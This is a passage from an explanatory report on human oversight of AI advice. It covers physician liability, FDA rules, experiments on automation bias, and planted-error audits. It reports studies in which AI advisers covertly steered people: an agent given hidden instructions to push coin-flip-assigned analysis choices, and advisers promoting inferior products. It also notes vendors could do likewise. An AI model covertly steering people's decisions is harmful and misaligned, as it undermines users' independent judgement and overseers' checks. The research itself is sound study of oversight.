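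The idea doesn't fit well when a radiologist dismisses a correct flag, because the radiologist could see the scan and was free to order another. Jurors might judge the radiologist's choice too harshly, but the radiologist did have a real choice. The idea fits better when software sorts patients before a physician sees them. If the software wrongly ranks someone with a heart attack as low priority, the physician may not know the patient is waiting. The idea also fits a case raised by the AMA, in which a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results and the physician can't check the inputs.

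Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes an Alabama lawsuit that illustrates the third condition. A patient died after a screening test for heart abnormalities, and the software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The clause may have accurately described who decided, but it also let the developer shift the risk to physicians by contract, whether or not they could detect the software's errors.

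The physician has formal authority over the diagnosis in all these cases. The radiologist who looks at the scan also has much of the effective authority, but in the triage case most of it belongs to the software's designers and the hospital managers who decided to use it. The FSMB's policy still makes the physician accountable in both cases.

In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended, and for hospitals, insurers and vendors to be liable for harm from products they require physicians to use. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an earlier AMA issue brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. Making whoever imposes a tool liable for it is sensible, since a physician who can't refuse the tool has less control. Broad protection for any physician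 who used AI as intended would go too far if it also covered one who ignored obvious signs of an error. It would also give physicians another reason to follow the software.

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) objects that clinicians remain liable while companies market "AI doctors" and try to avoid equivalent accountability. In May 2026, the federation set up a working group on AI that does clinical work with little or no physician supervision (FSMB, 2026). The federation's 2024 position is hard to apply to such AI, because a physician may not have made the decision.

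### Where the FDA draws the line

A 2016 US law exempts decision support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information such as patient records and guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision without replacing it. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

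Software that reads CT scans or heart sounds is therefore a device, even if it explains its output well. A program that suggests an antibiotic from the patient's record and shows the guideline behind the suggestion may be exempt. If the program displayed only "highly sensitive", as in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, it would probably fail the last condition, because a physician would have nothing to review.

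Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer quoted by Law360, explains that Congress saw no need to regulate such software because the decision was "still firmly the physician's". State medical boards would oversee the physician instead. The exemption and the boards' policy thus both depend on the assumption that the physician will catch the software's mistakes.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This spares physicians from inappropriate options added to fill out a list, and it also allows stronger recommendations to reach them without FDA review. The agency still treats software for urgent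 decisions as a device, because the physician would have no time to check its reasoning.

The condition about independent review concerns whether physicians can do such a review, and the experiments show that they often don't. Reviewing a language model's answer can also take a lot of work. Ashoo lists three steps: checking that the sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, that it interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. A physician can do the first in a minute by clicking a link, but the third may take as long as working out the answer without the software.

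The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework, according to Bettelheim's report on the AMA. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. A new framework for devices would not cover exempt software, for which the physician may be the only check before the advice reaches a patient. A hospital could at least test how well its physicians catch errors by giving them cases with known errors before it starts using the software.

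## Experiments on designs meant to reduce over-reliance

A hospital that tests its physicians on cases where the software's advice is known to be wrong may find that they miss too many of the errors. It could then have the software delay its advice, explain it or attach a warning. Researchers have tested all three changes, and some had disappointing results. Explanations, perhaps the most popular remedy, sometimes made people easier to mislead.

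### Answering before seeing the advice

The usual form of cognitive forcing requires people to record their own answer before seeing the system's recommendation. This makes them look at the evidence themselves, and any disagreement with the system gives them a reason to look again.

In an early test in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried several forcing designs on lay people making decisions about nutrition. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

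Forcing people to answer first did not help in a more demanding trial. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened and answered before seeing it, and could then change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation.

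The researchers edited the recommendations by hand so that the AI became steadily less accurate. It was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first ten cases to 58 percent in the last ten. The forcing group's first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so the sounds had not become harder. Bad advice was leading people to change correct answers they had already given.

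Every recommendation in the last ten cases was wrong, so accuracy in those cases equals the catch rate. Physicians who saw the advice first were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who had to answer first, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that 13-point gap is about 14 points either way, so the result is weak evidence that making physicians answer first does harm, and no evidence that it helps.

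Few of the physicians noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Only six mentioned it when asked an open question afterwards, and only 18 when asked directly whether the system had changed. Their average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Those who answered first became less confident in their initial answers, even though these were no less accurate. A physician who has just read "96 percent" and then disagrees with the software several times in a row might well assume the mistakes are their own.

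The first answers could still help a hospital notice when the AI becomes less reliable. Suppose a physician is right 75 percent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the two will disagree in 30 percent of cases. If its reliability falls to 60 percent, they will disagree in 45 percent. Over ten cases, disagreements would rise from about three to four or five, which could easily be chance. A hospital that pooled 1,000 first answers would see them rise from about 300 to about 450, which chance could not plausibly explain. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction.

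Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested the same two orders when the advice was mostly good. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The system analysed each case, then compared its diagnoses with the physician's, showing where they agreed and criticising both sets. Graders scored each answer on its diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps without knowing its source.

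| Who produced the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before they saw the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first and then revised | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, since the trial was designed to detect a difference of about ten. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The trial can't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice. The researchers planted no errors, and when an adviser is usually better than the person it advises, almost anything that makes the person follow it will raise scores. Still, among physicians who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, though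 they rose in 52.

The trial also exposed a flaw in asking a language model for a second opinion. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the model to ignore those answers, but it evidently did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3 percent when the AI had. A physician could therefore mistake a repetition of their own answer for independent agreement. The obvious fix is to have the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer.

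### Explaining the advice

An explanation should help a reviewer tell good advice from bad. For example, a loan officer who learns that the software counted one of a bakery's debts twice knows to discount its estimate. This works only if the explanation reveals the mistake and the officer checks the explanation against the file.

Written explanations from a language model did not have that effect in a study at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with social aims. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) recruited 72 experts and 156 other screeners to decide which entries should go forward. Some worked without AI. Others received GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, either alone or with a paragraph of reasons. The screeners made 3,002 decisions about 48 entries.

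Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes the researchers' latest analysis, in which recommendations without reasons improved screeners' decisions, as measured against an independent panel of experts. Recommendations with reasons did not, although screeners followed them more often. The reasons made screeners especially willing to follow advice to reject, so they turned down more entries that the panel would have advanced. The researchers think the screeners read the reasons instead of checking the entry.

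An earlier summary of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that AI recommendations, with or without reasons, led to better decisions than screening without AI. In both accounts, adding reasons did not improve decisions beyond the recommendation alone. It is less certain whether recommendations with reasons are better than no advice.

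People can follow mostly good advice more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right. When screeners see only the recommendations, they override half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones, so they decide 82 cases correctly. When a persuasive paragraph is added to each recommendation, they override only 30 percent of the wrong ones and 6 percent of the right ones. They now follow the advice in 89 cases instead of 82 but decide only about 81 correctly, because the paragraph makes them more likely to accept the advice without helping them see which recommendations are wrong.

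The same effect may occur in doctors. Digital Health Insights (2026) reported on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation, such as text written by a language model. In some situations the explanations appeared to do more harm than good.

A more radical design gives no recommendation and only lists the evidence for and against each possible answer, leaving the person to weigh it. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, compared this approach with having no AI and with receiving both a recommendation and evidence. The approach did not significantly improve decisions, and participants engaged little with the evidence, which the design relies on them to read carefully.

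Explanations can change decisions when they contain a fact the reader cares about. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants played loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have earned the lender more.

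The way participants were paid affected whether they wanted explanations. Those whose bonuses depended on loan repayment asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations hid the borrower's demographics or when the researchers presented the explanations as purely financial. If a bank rewards its loan officers for repayment and makes explanations optional, few officers may therefore choose to see them.

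In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and would have made their decisions more accurate. The loan officer is in the same position. The supermarket contract should change the officer's view of the software's estimate only if the estimate doesn't already reflect it, and an explanation could show whether it does.

### Warning people about particular recommendations

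A warning on a specific recommendation could be more useful than general advice to be sceptical, because it directs the reviewer's limited attention to the case that needs it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such warnings with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

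Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points on average. In the earlier trial with physicians in Pakistan, planted errors lowered the overall score by 14 points, so a 7.6-point gain might undo about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

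This is the most promising result among the designs discussed here, but it's unclear what produced it. The physicians received the benchmark figure and the rating together, so either could have helped, though only the rating could have shown them which recommendations to doubt. The rating also gave them the opinion of three more advisers, which makes it more than a nudge. The physicians may have become better at catching errors, or they may have deferred to the rating instead of to ChatGPT.

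That difference matters little to the patient when the light is correct. The risk is that all the models make the same error, since they learn from much of the same text and can repeat the same outdated guideline. A green light would then make the wrong advice harder to resist. The trial's planted errors may also have been easier for other models to detect than the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own, so a hospital should test the rating on real mistakes before relying on it.

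### Labelling the adviser as a machine

A simpler warning tells people that the advice came from AI, which should make them check it more carefully if they distrust machines. In Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, education experts reviewed identical student work with a score that the researchers had deliberately made too harsh or too lenient. A label attributed the score to either AI or a person, and the experts could revise it. The experts were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

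The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when teachers revised harsh grades, the results were 22 percent further from a fair grade if the original was labeled as coming from AI rather than a colleague. For example, if teachers left a colleague's harsh grade ten points too low, they would leave the same grade from AI about twelve points too low. The label made no significant difference for lenient grades.

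So the label had the opposite of a warning's intended effect, at least for errors that hurt students. Teachers may have assumed that a machine had no reason to be unfair. People still have a good claim to know when software graded their work, but an employer shouldn't count the label as a safeguard.

### Advisers and reviewers who can decline to answer

A system that withholds advice when its confidence is low could prevent some over-reliance, because people would see fewer wrong recommendations. Suppose the system would be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and withholds advice in the 200 where its confidence is lowest, which include 70 of those errors. Only 30 of the remaining 800 recommendations are wrong, which lowers the error rate from 10 percent to 3.75 percent. But the system would have been right in 130 of the 200 withheld cases, or 65 percent. Withholding advice improves the final decisions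 in those cases only if people working alone are right more often than that.

When an AI abstains from some decisions, this also affects how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. The AI always gave advice to one group, but showed the other "No advice available" for two decisions in the middle. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

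Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 38 percent with the constant adviser and 53 percent with the selective one. Among the rest, it fell from 73 to 68 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-described experts seem to tire of weighing one recommendation after another, and they had less of that work with the selective adviser.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the result concerns under-reliance. A selective adviser might help a hospital whose specialists ignore good recommendations, but it could do harm where the advice is often wrong, because accepting more of it would lead to more errors.

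The participants also had no way to check whether the adviser was actually selective. The researchers told them it would offer advice when its input was judged beneficial, but chose the cases without advice at random. The experts still became more receptive. A vendor could gain the same extra acceptance with a system that cannot detect when it is likely to be wrong.

AI advice seems to make people less willing to decline to answer a question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could always decline. The researchers had picked questions that the AI got wrong. With AI available, participants almost never declined. They answered more questions than people without AI but were correct about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled.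 The effect was the same whether participants asked for the advice or the screen displayed it automatically.

Paying participants for right answers and penalising wrong ones made them seek and follow the advice less, answer more accurately and say "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI. An employer could apply this by letting reviewers pass a file on as undecided without penalty. Otherwise, a reviewer who has no view of the case must still choose something, and the easiest choice is to accept the recommendation.

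### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging oversight. A person and an AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the heart-sound trial, physicians scored 81 percent while the AI was reliable and right 90 percent of the time, so they failed the first standard. They failed the second after the AI deteriorated.

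*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the largest synthesis of such comparisons. It pools 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Neither explanations nor confidence figures significantly changed that shortfall.

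When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower performance. Someone who is good at a task is probably also better at noticing wrong advice, and so more likely to meet the accuracy condition for a human final say. Vaccaro and her colleagues also found losses in decision tasks and better results in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Almost everything a judge or claims reviewer does with a recommendation is decision-making.

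The experiments predate today's models, so the averages may have shifted. The pattern gives little reason to expect better AI alone to solve the problem, because as systems improve, a human reviewer lowers accuracy on more tasks. The trial by Everett and colleagues fits this pattern, since its physicians improved a good deal with the AI's help but still scored no higher than the AI alone.

An organisation can also combine a physician's judgment with the software's without showing anyone a recommendation, so that nobody can defer to one. The physician and the software answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they differ, a second physician decides without seeing either answer. Suppose the software is right 90 percent of the time, each physician is right 80 percent of the time, the question has two possible answers and all their mistakes are independent. Out of every 100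 cases, the first physician and the software agree on 74 on average, and are right on 72 of those. The second physician is needed for only the other 26 and gets 80 percent of them right. Overall accuracy is 92.8 percent, better than any of the three alone. The gain shrinks if the same cases are hard for both physicians and software, as they often will be.

### Whether deference is wrong when the advice is right

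These experiments treat deference as a problem when it produces errors. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx argue that deference is wrong even when the advice is correct, because it displaces the operator's own judgement.

Two radiologists might each approve a correct AI report, one after studying the scan and agreeing, the other simply trusting the software. Their patients receive the same diagnosis, but the second radiologist has not done what the hospital employs a radiologist to do, and was right only because the software was. On this view, the good result doesn't excuse the omission, just as an empty road doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light.

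When the physician defers to the software, the hospital also loses an independent check, and it may not notice. In the two-answer example above, a diagnosis that the physician and the software reached independently is right about 97 percent of the time. If the physician defers, a diagnosis they agree on is right only 90 percent of the time, which is the accuracy of the software alone. The physician's signature looks the same in both cases, so anyone who relies on a deferring physician's signature as a check will be overconfident.

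Deference may also weaken people's ability to judge for themselves. In an observational study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), Polish endoscopists detected precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of unassisted colonoscopies before their centres began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Something other than AI may have caused the decline. If AI was the cause, deferring to the software when it was right made physicians less useful when it was absent or wrong.

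The strongest objection is that this argument protects the operator's judgement at the patient's expense. Suppose the software is right in 95 percent of cases and a physician working alone is right in 85 percent. Across 1,000 patients, a physician who always acts on their own judgement would make 150 mistakes, while one who always defers would make 50. It is hard to tell the 100 additional patients who were misdiagnosed that they received something more valuable than a correct diagnosis. People also routinely defer without doing wrong. Physicians accept a laboratory's blood cell counts without repeating them, and pilots who follow a TCAS collision-avoidance advisory without assessing the traffic themselves are doing their job properly.

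A defender could reply that deciding to trust a laboratory is itself a judgement. A physician who has seen how the software performed on similar patients, and concludes that it is more reliable than they are, has judged the software instead of the scan. That seems right, but then deference can be the responsible choice, and the fault lies in deferring without knowing whether the system is reliable enough to justify it. A physician who can't see results from tests of the software can't make that judgement, and neither could the participants who believed in the selective adviser.

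The objection is stronger than Jovchevski and colleagues' argument when a task has a right answer and the system has been thoroughly tested on similar cases. The hospital should then say openly that the software makes the diagnosis, and not present the signature as a second opinion. The argument still applies where the organisation wants an independent check, and where the person is supposed to supply something the software can't know, such as which risks a patient is willing to take.

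### Planted errors and other organisational checks

An organisation can test whether its reviewers check recommendations independently by mixing cases with known answers into their ordinary work. Some of these cases should carry wrong recommendations, and the share of those that reviewers catch is their catch rate. Others should carry correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Somebody has to intercept each planted file before it affects a real patient or applicant.

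Ordinary audits find too few wrong recommendations when the software is accurate. Planting errors largely solves this problem by supplying the 96 or so needed for a reasonable estimate. To reach that number in a year, a reviewer who handles 50 files a day would see one planted error every two or three working days.

Planted errors could also give reviewers a reason to keep looking. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI makes it harder and more expensive to motivate the people who oversee it. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort and catches half of the errors, while skipping the check catches none. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, the bonus for each catch must be at least $400 to make checking worthwhile. If planted errors raise the share to five in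 100, $80 is enough.

There is a precedent in airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards which ones they missed. Laboratory research suggests this might help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Later work attributed much of this difference to people being less willing to report a target when targets are rare, so making targets more common also produces more false alarms. For reviewers of AI advice, that would mean overriding correct advice more often.

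The heart-sound, nudge and grading experiments all used deliberately wrong advice, so they show that this method can reveal over-reliance among professionals. None of them tested whether regularly planting errors makes reviewers better at their everyday work. Any benefit could be limited because reviewers may learn to recognise the planted files, particularly if the errors are crude. A good score also measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and the most damaging failures may be ones that nobody expected.

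If reviewers catch few planted errors, that shouldn't automatically count against them. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four things a clinician needs to oversee AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Hospitals can use planted errors to help find out which is missing. If a hospital halves the caseload of some randomly chosen reviewers and their catch rate doubles, the others were short of time, and the manager who set the caseload should answer for that.

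The organisation also has to keep checking the software, because a catch rate means little unless it knows how often the software makes errors. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price for evaluating medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians. Once a product is on the market, experts would audit random samples of its output. Price aims to make some systems safe enough to use where clinicians are scarce, but the audits would be just as useful where a physician still has to sign off. Together with the results from planted files, they would show whether reviewers remove more errors than they add. If they don't, the hospital would have to give them more time, restrict their overrides to cases where they have information the software lacks, or let the software decide.

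## Analysts and lawyers who work with generative AI

Planted errors work only if somebody knows the right answer in advance. Much professional work has several acceptable answers, and the professional has to choose one and defend it. Analysts, consultants and lawyers increasingly make these choices with generative AI, which writes text or code on request and can generate arguments for one of the options while doing the work.

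### An adviser that also does the work

The loan officer's software estimates a 31 percent chance of default. If the officer objects that the bakery has a new supermarket contract, the figure doesn't change. A generative adviser could reply that the contract guarantees no minimum order and that the bakery would have to borrow to buy a second oven. It could then draft the refusal letter. The officer would then have to answer an argument as well as a number, and people adopt arguments as their own more easily than numbers.

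An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files and running code, and makes small decisions along the way. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own programming agent. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, while the agent made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. The agent took about ten actions for each instruction. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the decisions and attributed them to the user or the agent.

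This division of labour seems safe if execution decisions don't affect the conclusion, but in data analysis they often do. One line of code may determine whether every farm counts equally or large farms get more weight, and that choice can determine whether a farm programme appears to work.

### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and offers advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial for Anthropic, published as *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). Fifty analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative and then recommended whether to extend it to all members or end it.

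The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) describes the design in detail. About 40 percent of the cooperative's members had paid to join the service. The board wanted to continue the service only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but had not defined productivity. All the analysts had passed a test on causal inference, the methods for working out from data whether one thing caused another. Ninety percent rated themselves proficient or expert.

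The analysts had to make four choices before they could estimate the service's effect.

| Decision | The two options | Share who chose the option their agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Harvest per hectare, or harvest per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after enrolment, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
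| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

For each analyst, a separate coin flip set which option the agent favoured on each of these decisions and on the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to raise its preferred option when the decision came up and to make the strongest honest case for it. The agent could not lie, invent data or conceal unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the instructions, and the German technology writer Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that none of them guessed the agent's views had been assigned.

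Whether the service passes the board's test could depend on which productivity measure is chosen. If the service raises the harvest per hectare by 5 percent, but farms spend 3 percent more on fertiliser and labour to achieve it, the harvest per dollar of cost rises by only 1.9 percent (1.05 ÷ 1.03 = 1.019). The service then passes on harvest per hectare but fails on harvest per dollar. The first measure makes sense if the members are short of land, and the second if they are short of money. More data would not settle which measure the board should use.

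An analyst could ask the board which measure to use, or choose one and explain why. In the trial, some agents recommended harvest per hectare and others recommended harvest per unit of cost, and 92 percent of analysts chose the measure their own agent recommended.

### What the analysts chose and how they explained it

Across the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option the agent preferred 86 percent of the time. The agent's preferences were set by coin flip, so analysts who ignored them would have matched them only about half the time. The difference therefore points to deference rather than independent agreement.

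Herdağdelen and colleagues also report the effect as 72 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 83. This is the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. It is as if the coin determined 72 of every 100 decisions and the analysts would have chosen the same way regardless in the other 28. About half of those 28 would match the agent by chance, so about 86 of every 100 decisions (72 + 14) would match it in total.

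In 38 cases, the analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 percent when it agreed, though the figures are rough because there were so few cases. One of these analysts had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent argued against two of the choices in the plan, and the analyst accepted its recommendation.

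More often, the agent gave its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Cornelißen reports that this happened in 77 percent of decisions, and that in 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Another Chinese account, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

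The agent's preference had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54 percent of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favoured ending it. The researchers estimated the effect at 17 percentage points. If the agent had no influence, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance.

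By that stage, however, the analysts had little room left for judgement, because their estimate either reached the board's threshold or didn't. In a further analysis, the agent's four earlier preferences correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 percent figure, but it suggests that the agent influenced the answer mainly through technical choices that the board might never hear about.

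Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice without being able to reread their conversations with the agent. In their explanations, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Average confidence in the recommendation was 71 out of 100 among analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices and 73 among the others.

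The 15 percent figure is less damning than it sounds, because the questionnaire asked why the analyst had preferred one option, and a good argument properly answers that question wherever it came from. But a manager reading these explanations would take them as evidence that the analyst had weighed both options, when in many cases the analyst had heard the case for only one.

### How far the result reaches

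Fifty people are enough to establish an effect this large, but too few to show much about which kinds of analyst resist it. The cooperative and its data were invented, so the answer had no consequences for real farmers. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and someone who had worked with farmers for twenty years might have had firm views about how to measure a harvest. Almost a third of the analysts had no more than two years' experience in analysis.

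The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Researchers register plans in advance so that they can't choose whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Late registration weakens that safeguard, though it could hardly explain a gap between 50 percent and 86 percent.

A more important limit is that the agent had instructions to take sides, and an ordinary agent may not argue so persistently. An ordinary agent does seem to have preferences, since one without assigned views chose the same five options in 91 percent of test runs. The trial shows that analysts tend to adopt the preferences an agent argues for, but it doesn't measure how strongly an ordinary agent would influence them.

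Findings from other studies differ on how easily a prompt can change an agent's analysis. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave coding agents an anti-immigration belief before they analysed data on immigration. The agents' average estimates barely moved, whereas human researchers' estimates tended to shift in the direction of their own attitudes. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, agents' conclusions about whether something affected disease risk depended heavily on whether the task's framing fitted prior expectations. So whoever writes an agent's instructions can probably influence some analyses but not others.

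Another eleven people in the Anthropic trial chose to work without AI. Six of them made serious mistakes in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. The difference in errors is probably too large to be due to chance. But the researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and those who declined the agent may have differed in skill or effort.

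*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports contrary evidence on errors. Twenty professionals used the same agent on a company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more of the work completed more of it but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The more expert participants tended to break the task into parts and check the agent's work, and they completed less as a result. An agent may well reduce coding mistakes for people who check its work, but also influence choices that they would not question when checking for mistakes.

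### When neither option is wrong

In the farm trial, the researchers chose options that a competent analyst could defend. None of the agent's recommendations was wrong, so even an analyst who followed all of them had not over-relied on the agent. There were no errors to catch, so the trial has no catch rate. The accuracy condition for a human final say cannot be applied where p, the chance that the advice is right, has no meaning.

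Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about matters such as buying a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work. Some advisers covertly promoted an inferior option, such as a product that didn't exist. They shifted people's preferences toward the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, and most participants still called them helpful. The researchers could point to the better option to show that these people were misled, but nobody could do the same for an analyst who had chosen harvest per hectare.

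The cooperative's board would have thought it was paying for someone to consider what its members needed, but a coin flip decided most of the choices. For one small study, one could reasonably conclude that this did no harm, since an analyst with no strong view has to choose somehow and a colleague might have been just as arbitrary.

The argument is also weaker when many teams use the same model. Human analysts have different habits, so their arbitrary choices tend to differ, and a reader can see how much the answer depends on those choices. Suppose ten teams study the same question, their agents all favour the same option in each of four decisions, and each team follows its agent's preference 86 percent of the time. If the four decisions are independent, about 55 percent of the teams will make all four favoured choices (0.86⁴). If the teams chose at random between two options each time,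 one in 16 would arrive at that combination. A board with ten reports might see five or six identical methods and mistake them for independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a "false consensus", including in AI safety research, where reviewers may use the model they are reviewing.

A shared preference can also be deliberate. The researchers set the agent's views with hidden instructions, and a company that supplies an agent could do the same. If the agent favoured the company's products over others that were about equally good, a reviewer who looked only for errors would find nothing to correct.

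In the trial, the analysts had formal authority over the method and the board over the service, but a coin toss effectively determined most analytical choices. In ordinary use, whoever shaped the agent's preferences through training or instructions would effectively determine them, perhaps without intending to, and the board would ask the analyst to explain the report.

The researchers suggest that agents could present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first, though designs that slow acceptance have had mixed results elsewhere. Users can also specify more of the method before delegating the analysis. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, the gap between the conclusions agents reached under two framings fell from 88 to 72 points when the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified the measurements taken after the exposure.

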